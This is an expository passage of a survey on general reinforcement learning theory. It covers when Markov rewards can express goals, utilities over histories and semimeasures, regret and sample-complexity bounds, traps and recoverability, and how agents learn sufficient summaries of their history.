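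Suppose an agent visits two states, each offering actions A and B, and the only acceptable policies use A in one state and B in the other. No Markov reward can express this task, because it would have to make both acceptable policies optimal. Then A and B would both be best actions in each state, so using A everywhere or B everywhere would also be optimal, though neither is acceptable.

If the agent visits the two states alternately, Alice is asking it to change its action every cycle. A reward of 1 for each change would express this, but it depends on the previous action, which the state doesn't include. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem. A more natural task of the same kind is to keep walking in the same direction across a grid, where any direction will do.

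Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face, as is usual in general reinforcement learning.

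Their negative results depend partly on what counts as a task. In one of their inexpressible tasks, one policy is preferred to another even though the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, exclude this case because the two policies always lead to the same outcomes. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories and ask which preferences a reward can express.

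They start from the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to found expected utility theory:

- **Completeness**: the agent can compare any two distributions, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity**: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence**: mixing X and Y with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't change which of them it prefers.
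- **Continuity**: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility u(h) for each history such that the agent prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. If the reward may depend on the history, we can define it from this utility alone, as the change in utility over each cycle, u(hae) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

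A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let x be what happens in one cycle, and let xh be the history that begins with x and continues with h. For each x there has to be a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two continuations g and h,

u(xh) − u(xg) = γ(x) · [u(h) − u(g)]

(Bowling and colleagues state the axiom for distributions and in terms of coin flips, since preferences alone contain no numbers.) So an earlier event may shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but it may never reverse it. Now let g be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes

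u(xh) = u(x) + γ(x) · u(h)

This is a discounted sum in which u(x) is the reward for x. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward whose discount may vary from event to event.

The task with the actions A and B breaks the fifth axiom because changing the action in the first state reverses the preference in the second. B is better after A, and A is better after B.

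Some other goals also break the axioms:

| Goal | Example | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another at 0 or above | X has income 5 and safety 0. Y has income 10 and safety −1, so X is preferred. After mixing each half and half with an option that has income 0 and safety 2, both are allowed and the mixture with Y earns more. | Independence |
| Avoid large variation in the total reward | Chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and then it chooses between 0 and 1. If variation counts heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got. | Temporal γ-indifference |

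The income and safety figures are made up, but Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. In the second row, the goal requires the agent to remember its first reward, even though the environment may be an MDP.

One response is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward singles out that set. Bowling and colleagues reply that using this extra freedom violates at least one axiom. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps the dependence on the past and generalises the Bellman equation instead. One of its axioms is that the decision maker always agrees with his future self once the next state is known. The resulting equation is still recursive, but how it combines time and risk can depend on the history.

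In the general model, the environment can base rewards on the whole history, so the limits on Markov rewards do not apply. But using changes in utility as rewards has drawbacks. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward, because it generally requires a complete memory of the past. Discounting must also be cancelled out. With γ = 0.99, the reward in cycle 1,000 would have to be about 23,000 times the change in utility, and the factor keeps growing. The rewards stay bounded only if the effect of later events on utility shrinks at least as fast as the discount. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) also points out that researchers have historically valued rewards more for being easy to compute with than for the range of goals they can express.

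### Utilities over histories

Wyeth and Hutter give the agent a utility function over histories directly, without any rewards. They want a theory that covers more kinds of agent, and they mention the concern that an agent like AIXI, which maximizes an external reward, would seek power to secure it. If μ is known and its probabilities add up to 1, the Bellman equation becomes

V*(h) = the largest value, over all actions a, of the sum, over all percepts e, of μ(e|ha) · V*(hae)

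There is no separate reward and no discount. Utility is assigned only to the complete history, and an infinite history has no last step at which to assign it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility to be continuous, so that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, but the reward of 1 − 1/t for waiting is not, because an agent that has waited a million cycles may still end up with almost 1 or with 0. If the utility is continuous, a best policy exists by much the same argument as before.

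Another difficulty arises when the agent does not know μ and predicts with a mixture of candidate programs. Some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept may then add up to less than 1, for example 0.9. Such a distribution is called a *semimeasure*, and the agent has to decide what the missing 0.1 means.

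The missing probability of 0.1 is usually read as *death*, meaning that the interaction ends with that probability. The agent then needs a utility for histories that stop, and in the standard theory this is the sum of the rewards received so far. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death, and they propose reading it as *ignorance*. The candidate that stopped has made no prediction, so the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation of the history. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing part.

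To get a single number from this set, they use the *Choquet integral*. For a utility that is never negative, it is

the integral, over all levels b from 0 upwards, of the probability that the utility is at least b

With ordinary probabilities, this equals the expected utility, while with a semimeasure it equals the lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. In effect, the agent assumes the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

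The choice of reading can change which policy is best. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. After the risky action, the probabilities of the next percept add up to only 1/2. The weight of cycle t is 1/2ᵗ, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing half means death, always taking the risk is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

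and the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per cycle, because the example has no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 1 plus an extra 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 4/3, and is the better policy. A third option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction, is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe | Risky, with 1 subtracted from every reward | Safe, with 1 subtracted |
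|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 4/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rescaled to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns show a weakness of the death reading. Subtracting the same amount from every reward should not change how policies rank, and with ordinary probabilities it doesn't. But if missing probability means death, the subtraction makes the risky policy better than the safe one, because it lowers the value of staying alive while death still counts as 0. Under the ignorance reading, the ranking stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in which agents with only negative rewards become suicidal.

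The two readings agree in the case that the standard theory usually assumes, where no reward is negative and a reward of 0 is possible. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards then equals the usual value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. The Choquet version can be easier to approximate by computer, but it cannot represent every utility that the death reading allows, such as one that ranks dying below every possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way of rescaling instead.

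## Which guarantees of learning in Markov decision processes are lost?

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to try actions to find out what they do, and it loses reward by doing so. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, theorems bound this loss. Their proofs rely on the agent visiting the same states many times, and some also require that it can get back from a bad state to a good one. In a general environment, the agent may be unable to do either.

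### What theory guarantees for finite MDPs

*Q-learning* is an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q*(s,a) for every state s and action a. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it adds to this estimate

α · [r + γ · (the largest current estimate in s′) − (the current estimate for s and a)]

where the step size α is between 0 and 1. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values if the rewards are bounded, the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each state and action, the step sizes must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets this condition. If the steps shrank too fast, the estimates could stop short of the true values. If they didn't shrink at all, chance would keep moving the estimates.

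This theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, but bounds on *regret* do. Regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned in T cycles minus the reward that the agent did earn. The best-known bound is for UCRL2, an algorithm by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner. As Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, report, its regret is at most of the order of

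D · S · √(A · T)

apart from logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of cycles. D is the *diameter* of the MDP. To find it, take the fastest policy for getting from each state to each other state, and work out how many cycles the journey takes on average. D is the longest of these average times.

Four times as many cycles only double this bound, so the average regret per cycle approaches 0. It may do so very slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1, *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the bound on the average as

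34 · D · S · √(A · log(T/δ) / T)

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 560 billion cycles. This is a worst case, but part of it is unavoidable. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a lower bound of order √(D·S·A·T), also by Auer and colleagues, and Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, claim an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

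When rewards are discounted, researchers more often bound the *sample complexity*. An algorithm has sample complexity C if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is more than ε below the best value in at most C cycles. Leike cites a bound by Lattimore and Hutter of the order of

K / (ε² · (1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ)

where K is the number of transitions (state, action and next state) that have positive probability. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 1,000. The diameter doesn't appear, because the definition compares the agent only with the best it can still do from where it is.

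### Where the proofs use repetition and return

UCRL2 counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. After N visits to a pair of state and action, it compares the observed frequencies of the next states with every possible set of probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), it keeps those whose differences from the frequencies add up to at most

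√(14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N)

where t is the current cycle. It has a similar interval for the rewards. Among all the MDPs that fit these intervals, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest attainable average reward and follows its best policy until some count has doubled. An action that the agent has rarely taken has a wide interval, so it may still look very good, and the agent tries it.

The intervals shrink only when the agent visits the same state-action pair repeatedly. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so an interval excludes nothing until the value given by the formula falls below 2. In the example with 20 states and 4 actions, that would take about 1,300 visits to the same pair by cycle one million.

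The proof uses the diameter, D, to convert errors in probabilities into lost reward. If the model's probabilities are off by a small total e, the agent ends up in a state it didn't plan for with probability about e. From there it can reach the state it wanted in D cycles on average, so it loses at most about e · D. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) takes the same step for a related algorithm, multiplying D by a sum in which each term is the number of new visits divided by the square root of the number of earlier visits.

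For a pair visited N times, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. With T visits spread over S · A pairs, the total over all pairs is at most 2√(S · A · T). Multiplying this by D and by the √S from the interval gives a bound of order D · S · √(A · T).

If every history counts as a state, no state repeats, so N never exceeds 1 and the intervals never exclude anything. For the same reason, the diameter is infinite and Q-learning changes each estimate at most once. (Running it on the latest observation brings back repetition, but the theorem no longer applies if the observations aren't Markov.)

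In a finite POMDP the hidden states do repeat, but the agent can't count its visits to each one because it can't tell which one it is in. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) cite exponential bounds for this case by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, which they describe as essentially unimprovable.

### A trap in the first cycle

Even if the agent observes the state and there are only a few states, a single irreversible action can rule out any useful guarantee. Hutter shows this with an example called HeavenHell, in which an agent has to open one of two doors. In environment L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle ("heaven") and the right door to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). In environment R, the doors are swapped. In both environments, no later action changes the rewards.

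A policy that opens the left door with probability p earns an average of p per cycle in L and 1 − p in R. The smaller of the two is at most 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than half the reward an informed agent would get. The regret after T cycles is (1 − p)T in L and pT in R, so in at least one of them it is T/2 or more and grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

More memory, computing power or time would not help, because the agent must choose before it receives any percept that could distinguish L from R. With n doors, only one of which is good, every policy opens some door with probability at most 1/n, so the guaranteed share falls to 1/n. A prior can give the agent a reason to prefer one door, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. An agent that gives L a weight of 0.9 opens the left door and earns nothing if it is in R.

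The diameter in this example is infinite because there is no way out of hell. But an infinite diameter does not always mean a trap. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares two kinds of MDP. In one, a risky action eventually takes the agent to a much better state, but it succeeds only with a small probability q, so the diameter is 1/q. In the other, q is 0 and the agent can never reach the better state. However often the action fails, the agent can't rule out that q is positive but very small, so it has to keep trying. The paper proves that an efficient learner without prior knowledge can't achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite. In its experiment, though, regret grew only like √T, which is much better than in the example with the doors.

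### Environments that forgive mistakes

Work on MDPs usually excludes traps by assuming that the MDP is *weakly communicating*. *REGAL* (2012) defines this to mean that the agent can get from any state in one set to any other state in that set, and that it eventually leaves all remaining states for good, whatever it does. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) still describes this as one of the most general settings with positive results. In a general environment no history occurs twice, so a comparable condition has to concern whether the agent can get back to high rewards.

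Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, first require that after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward. This condition is enough for an agent to come close to the best average repeatedly, but it does not ensure that the agent stays close, because recovery may take too long.

In their example, action A always gives a reward of 1. In the base environment, action B always gives 0. Each of the other environments has its own threshold s, and looks the same as the base environment until the agent has taken A at least s times and then takes B more times in a row than it has ever taken A. From then on, B gives 2 as long as this run stays longer than the total number of A's. To find the reward of 2 in all of these environments, the agent must keep taking B more times in a row than it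 has taken A in total. If it is in the base environment, its average reward is below 1/2 at the end of every such run, although always taking A would have given it an average of 1.

Ryabko and Hutter therefore also require that the reward lost in recovering from k bad actions grow more slowly than k. For any countable class of environments that meet this condition, they construct a policy that achieves the best average reward in every one of them. The condition covers all finite *ergodic* MDPs, where some policy visits every state infinitely often, and some environments that no finite POMDP can represent.

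Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state a condition for discounted rewards. With V* again scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an environment is *recoverable* if

the largest value, over all policies π, of | E*[V*(hₜ)] − Eπ[V*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞

E* averages over the histories that the best policy produces, and Eπ averages over those that π produces. So if t is large, an agent that follows the worst policy until cycle t and then switches to the best one must lose almost nothing from then on. With the two doors, the difference stays at 1 forever.

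A finite diameter limits how many cycles it takes to get back. Recoverability limits how much value is lost on the way, and this depends on the discount. Take a machine that pays 1 per cycle while it runs. The agent can switch it off, and restarting it takes ten cycles without reward. The diameter is 10. If the machine has just been switched off, the agent loses this share of its remaining value:

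| Discount | At cycle 100 | At cycle 10,000 | At cycle 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Subgeometric, e^(−√t)/√t | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |

The machine is not recoverable with the geometric discount, even though the agent can always restart it. Leike and colleagues note that weakly communicating finite POMDPs are recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

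Regret over T steps provably grows more slowly than T in a recoverable environment if the agent's value approaches the best attainable value, as it does under Thompson sampling. The theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and decreasing, and that the horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age. The horizon condition excludes the power discount, under which the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring. Unlike the bound for UCRL2, the theorem doesn't give the rate at which average regret falls.

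Other researchers allow traps but give the agent help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, such as which door to open. The agent observes the state and assumes that what it learns in one state mostly applies to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks can both grow more slowly than T.

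This does not require states to repeat, but learning can be very slow. For a state space with n dimensions, the bound on regret after T cycles grows like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average regret takes about four million times as many cycles.

### Learning without repeated visits

Lattimore and colleagues show that an agent can also learn in environments that depend on the whole history, if it knows that the true one is among N candidates. The candidates can be of any kind. Their algorithm, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), compares what the candidates predict about reward:

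1. It considers the best policy for each remaining candidate, and finds the policy and the two candidates whose predictions for the discounted reward over the next d cycles differ most. The number d is 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithmic factor.
2. If the predictions differ by more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for d cycles as a test. MERL then compares the reward with both predictions.
3. Otherwise, the agent follows the best policy for the first candidate on the list for one cycle. This is nearly optimal whichever candidate is true, because the candidates almost agree about the value of all these policies.
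4. MERL removes a candidate when its errors add up to too much.

The error is the prediction minus the reward for the candidate with the higher prediction, and the reward minus the prediction for the other. MERL rescales the errors to at most 1. The true candidate's errors average 0, so after E tests their sum is usually no more than about √E. If a candidate's predictions are consistently wrong, its sum grows in proportion to E. MERL removes a candidate when its sum reaches √(2E · log(E/δ₁)), where a small δ₁ keeps the risk of removing the true candidate low.

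With δ₁ = 0.001, a candidate whose error averages 0.1 reaches the limit after about 3,000 tests, and one whose error averages 0.05 reaches it after about 13,000. No history has to repeat, because tests after different histories contribute to the same sum.

The resulting sample complexity is at most of the order of

N / (ε² · (1 − γ)³) · log²(N / (δε(1 − γ)))

MERL needs at most N/(ε²(1−γ)²) tests, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant of 65,536, and each test takes about 1/(1−γ) cycles. The bound does not depend on a number of states or a diameter.

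The bound grows slightly faster than N, the number of candidate environments, and for some classes no algorithm can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues construct N candidates with N actions, where a different action is slightly better than the rest in each candidate. Trying one action gives no information about the others, so every algorithm needs a number of cycles at least proportional to N. A combination lock is a simpler example. If only the correct 20-bit code earns a reward, an agent may have to enter 1,048,575 wrong codes first, although a very short program can describe the lock. Hutter uses an example of this kind to argue that the length of the shortest program for an environment does not by itself give a useful bound on the agent's errors.

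For other classes, the bound is far too pessimistic. The number of candidates needed to cover all MDPs with S states grows exponentially with S, but the sample complexity of algorithms designed for MDPs grows at most with S². What the agent learns about one state rules out many MDPs at once, and MERL's bound doesn't reflect this.

An infinite class is learnable in this sense if a finite number of candidates can approximate it. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If N balls of radius ε cover a compact class, a version of MERL achieves the same bound with an accuracy of 2ε. Without compactness there is in general no finite bound. The class of all environments has none because, for every policy, it contains an environment in which that policy fails infinitely often. The class of all computable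 environments, which are among AIXI's candidates, has none either. MERL is also impractical for most finite classes, because finding the best policy for a candidate can take time exponential in the horizon.

### Errors along the agent's own history

MERL's bound holds even if some candidates contain traps, but it doesn't guarantee that MERL avoids them. If the candidates are L and R, they differ completely in what is behind each door, so MERL opens one as a test. In one of the two environments, this puts the agent in hell.

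The bound survives because sample complexity counts the cycles in which

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) > ε

where V is the value of the agent's policy and hₜ is the history that the agent has actually produced. Once it is in hell, the best attainable value is 0, so an agent that earns 0 is doing as well as possible. Regret compares it with an agent that opened the other door:

| First action | Regret after T cycles | Cycles counted as errors |
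|---|---|---|
| Open the good door | 0 | 0 |
| Open the bad door | T | 1 |

Hutter considers it fairer to count the fall as one error, because an agent shouldn't get too much blame for one wrong decision that it had too little information to make correctly. This is reasonable for the two doors, where no agent could have known which to choose, but the same rule applies when the agent can see the trap. Suppose it can either work on a difficult learning problem, which would take thousands of errors to solve, or jump into a pit where every later reward is 0. Jumping counts as a single error, so an algorithm that minimizes sample complexity should jump. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a failure of the criterion rather than of MERL. MERL does not seek out such pits, so it may have a worse sample complexity than an algorithm that does.

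## Which summaries of the history are enough, and how are they learned?

The guarantees for finite MDPs rely on states that occur many times, but a history never occurs twice. An agent can instead use a summary φ(h) of the history h that takes only a few values, so that the same values recur. In the corridor, the summary is just the signal. The function φ is called a *feature map*, and a good one drops as much of the history as possible while keeping everything that affects future reward.

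### When a summary is sufficient

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, require two things of a summary, for every history h and action a:

- **Reward**: the expected next reward depends on h only through φ(h).
- **Self-prediction**: the probabilities of the next summary depend on h only through φ(h).

A planner can then treat the summaries as the states of an MDP, and the best policy for this MDP does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. The proof works backwards from the last cycle. If the summaries give the correct values one cycle later, self-prediction gives the correct average of those values, and the reward condition gives the next reward. So the summaries also give the correct Q-values in the current cycle.

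A summary can be sufficient without predicting the next observation. Suppose the agent's room contains a television that shows random pictures, which don't affect the reward or anything else. A summary that leaves out the pictures can't predict what the agent will see, but it can still predict the reward and the next summary.

The whole history is always sufficient, but many problems have a much smaller summary. Subramanian and colleagues list these among others:

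| Problem | Sufficient summary |
|---|---|
| MDP | The current state |
| MDP whose state the agent observes a few cycles late | The last state observed and the actions since then |
| Machine that wears out, in a way only an inspection reveals | Its condition after the last inspection, and the time since then |
| POMDP | The probability of each hidden state |

The agent can keep the summary for the machine without knowing how fast the machine wears out. It can then use standard reinforcement learning to find out when to inspect.

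### The tiger problem

The summary for a POMDP is its *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the history. In a standard example, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The tiger never moves, and in the version used here the problem ends when the agent opens a door.

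After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After two, it is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. One growl from each side therefore cancel out, in whatever order they come. If d is the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right, the belief is

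p = 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵈ)

After listening twenty times, the agent has one of 1,048,576 possible histories but only one of 21 possible values of d. It needs to remember nothing else. The lead of one side over the other also determines when to stop listening:

| Lead at which the agent opens the other door | Belief in the tiger's side | Expected reward for opening | Average cost of listening | Total |
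|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best policy waits for a lead of three, so it uses only the values of d from −3 to 3.

To calculate p, the agent has to know that its hearing is 85% accurate. Subramanian and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown environment therefore can't construct a belief state. But it can still count growls and learn over many rounds which lead yields the most reward.

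### Why exact planning is hard

Most belief states don't reduce to a count. With n hidden states, the belief is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, and it can take infinitely many values. For a fixed number of remaining cycles, though, the best value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, one for each plan. With one cycle left, the tiger problem has three plans, worth 110p − 100 (open right), 10 − 110p (open left) and −1 (listen). There are 11 plans with two cycles left, 123 with three and 15,131 with four. A planner can discard plans that are not best for any belief, but in hard problems too many remain.

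Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. According to Subramanian and colleagues, exact algorithms take time exponential in the number of hidden states in the worst case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that for some versions without a time limit, no algorithm can decide whether a good enough plan exists. Many practical planners therefore calculate values only for a sample of beliefs.

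### Predictions in place of hidden states

A *predictive state representation* (PSR) summarises the history without hidden states, using the probabilities of a few *tests*, which are possible sequences of future observations given certain actions.

In the tiger problem, a single test is enough. Let q be the probability that the next growl comes from the left. The probability of two growls in a row from the left is then always q − 0.1275. This gives a rule for updating q:

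- after a growl from the left, the new q is (q − 0.1275) / q
- after a growl from the right, the new q is 0.1275 / (1 − q)

Starting from 0.5, two growls from the left raise q to 0.745 and then to about 0.829, and a growl from the right then lowers it back to 0.745. The probability of finding the tiger behind the left door is also a linear function of q. The rule doesn't use the tiger's position, and the agent could estimate the number 0.1275 from the growls over many rounds.

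A complete description of an environment would be an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. A PSR keeps only the probabilities of a set of *core tests* and computes those of all other tests as linear functions of them. A POMDP with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests, but finding these tests from data is difficult. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014), a review of work on learning feature maps, reports that methods based on linear algebra have made much progress on this problem.

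### Suffix trees

Andrew McCallum's U-tree algorithm of 1996 summarizes the history by its most recent part, and the length of that part depends on what it contains. Suppose observations are 0 or 1, and the states are the endings 0, 01, 011 and 111. If the last observation is 0, the agent looks no further. If it is 1, the agent looks back until it finds a 0 or has read three observations. This takes four states, while a fixed window of three observations would take eight.

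The endings form a *suffix tree*, in which each step down is a step back in time. U-tree grows the tree by splitting a state when the data suggest that looking further back would improve its estimate of future reward.

Suffix trees work well when the relevant information is recent. In the corridor, the tree has to reach back to the signal, and random wall patterns would multiply its branches. In the tiger problem, no fixed depth is always enough. Growls that alternate between left and right do not change the lead, so two histories can end in the same long alternation and have different leads.

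### Summaries that are almost sufficient

A summary that an agent learns from data will rarely be exactly sufficient. Subramanian and colleagues prove a limit on what the agent loses by using an *approximate information state*. This is a summary with two possible errors: its prediction of the next reward is wrong by at most ε, and its probabilities for the next summary differ from the true ones by at most δ in total. For T cycles with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, their theorem implies that a policy that is best according to the summary loses at most

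2Tε + δ · T(T − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to T because an error in the predicted reward affects only one cycle. An error in predicting the next summary affects the estimated value of everything that follows, so the second term grows with the square of T. If T is 100 and both errors are 0.001, the agent loses at most 5.2 of a possible 100. If δ is 0.01, the limit rises to 49.7, almost half of the possible total, so the guarantee is weak. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) claims a tighter bound than an earlier version of this result.

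A neural network can learn such a summary by reducing both errors on recorded data, without any information about the hidden states. But the theorem requires the errors to be small for every possible history, and the data contain only the histories the agent has encountered.

### Choosing a feature map by code length

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to compare feature maps using only the agent's own history. His criterion rests on the idea that a good model of some data allows a short description of them. A map φ turns the history into a sequence of states, and its cost is

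Cost(φ) = CL(states, given the actions) + CL(rewards, given the states and actions) + CL(φ)

where CL is the code length in bits. The code treats the states as those of an MDP. For each state and action, it records how often each next state followed, and then which one followed each time. For n outcomes of m kinds, this takes about

n · H + (m − 1)/2 · log₂ n

bits. H is the entropy, the average number of bits per outcome. The second term pays for writing down the frequencies. Since n outcomes determine a frequency only to within about 1/√n, ½ · log₂ n bits are enough for each.

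Hutter's criterion selects the map φ from histories to states that gives the shortest total code for the states and rewards. A map that sends every history to the same state needs no code for the states, but the rewards may then look random, which makes their code long. If φ instead keeps the whole history, no state repeats and the code for the states becomes very long.

In his example, each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and there is only one action. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last k observations, and Hutter leaves out CL(φ). For 1,000 cycles, his formulas give these costs:

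| Observations kept | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Keeping two observations takes the fewest bits, as it should. Keeping three predicts no better and requires recording more frequencies. Keeping one takes slightly more bits than keeping none, because it adds as many bits to the states as it saves on the rewards.

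Keeping two observations shortens the code because each flip affects two rewards, and the code records the flip once, as part of a state, instead of twice. In the corridor, the signal affects only one reward. Suppose the agent walks the corridor many times and turns at random. A map that keeps the signal uses 1 bit per walk to record it, and the rewards then need no further bits. A map that omits the signal uses 1 bit per walk for the rewards instead. The map without the signal gives a shorter total code because it has fewer frequencies to record, although an agent that uses it can earn only ½ per walk instead of 1. Giving the reward code more weight would favor the map that keeps the signal.

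Hutter suspected that the cost function penalises large state spaces too much. He proposed a second version that encodes only the rewards, by averaging over all possible state sequences. This version would not help in the corridor, because averaging over the two signals makes each reward a coin flip again.

### Searching for a map

Hutter's search starts from a map and repeatedly changes it at random, either splitting a state in two or merging states. It accepts every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by b bits, it accepts the change with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so the search can escape from a map that no single change improves. It accepts an increase of one bit half the time and an increase of ten bits about once in a thousand times.

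For the current best map, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from counts and solves the Bellman equations. To encourage exploration, it also adds an imaginary high-reward state that seems easier to reach through rarely tried actions.

Daswani and colleagues summarise tests of such agents. One that used suffix trees as maps did about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI, on small problems including the tiger problem. Agents with ordinary suffix trees could not solve the T-maze, but agents whose trees had loops, which can represent long stretches of history compactly, did solve it. A further version was competitive on a partially observed form of Pac-Man, but it wasted much of its data because it discarded its trees at the start of every learning loop.

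Daswani and colleagues also describe a cost based on values. It looks for a map whose Q-values come close to satisfying the Bellman equation along the recorded history, by minimising

½ · the sum of [r + γ · (the largest Q in the next state) − Q(current state, action)]² + a penalty for complexity

This cost is lower for a summary that keeps the signal in the corridor, at least if the penalty is small, because without the signal no Q-value can match rewards that are sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. In general, minimizing the code-length cost may keep features that are irrelevant to value because they help predict the states, whereas minimizing this cost can drop them. An agent that used this cost beat MC-AIXI-CTW at Pac-Man.

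Leike nevertheless judged in 2016 that the search for a good cost function had not yet succeeded. The results up to 2014 partly support this. Daswani and colleagues say that most of the successes were on toy problems, and their work on Atari games was still in progress. Irrelevant features can distort the code-length cost, and the value-based cost that Daswani and colleagues tested gives the agent no model to plan with. Both costs are designed to find nearly sufficient maps, although a map can be useful even if its states are not Markov.

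### Memory in neural networks

Most later work leaves the summary to a neural network. A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it in every cycle:

new memory = f(old memory, latest observation)

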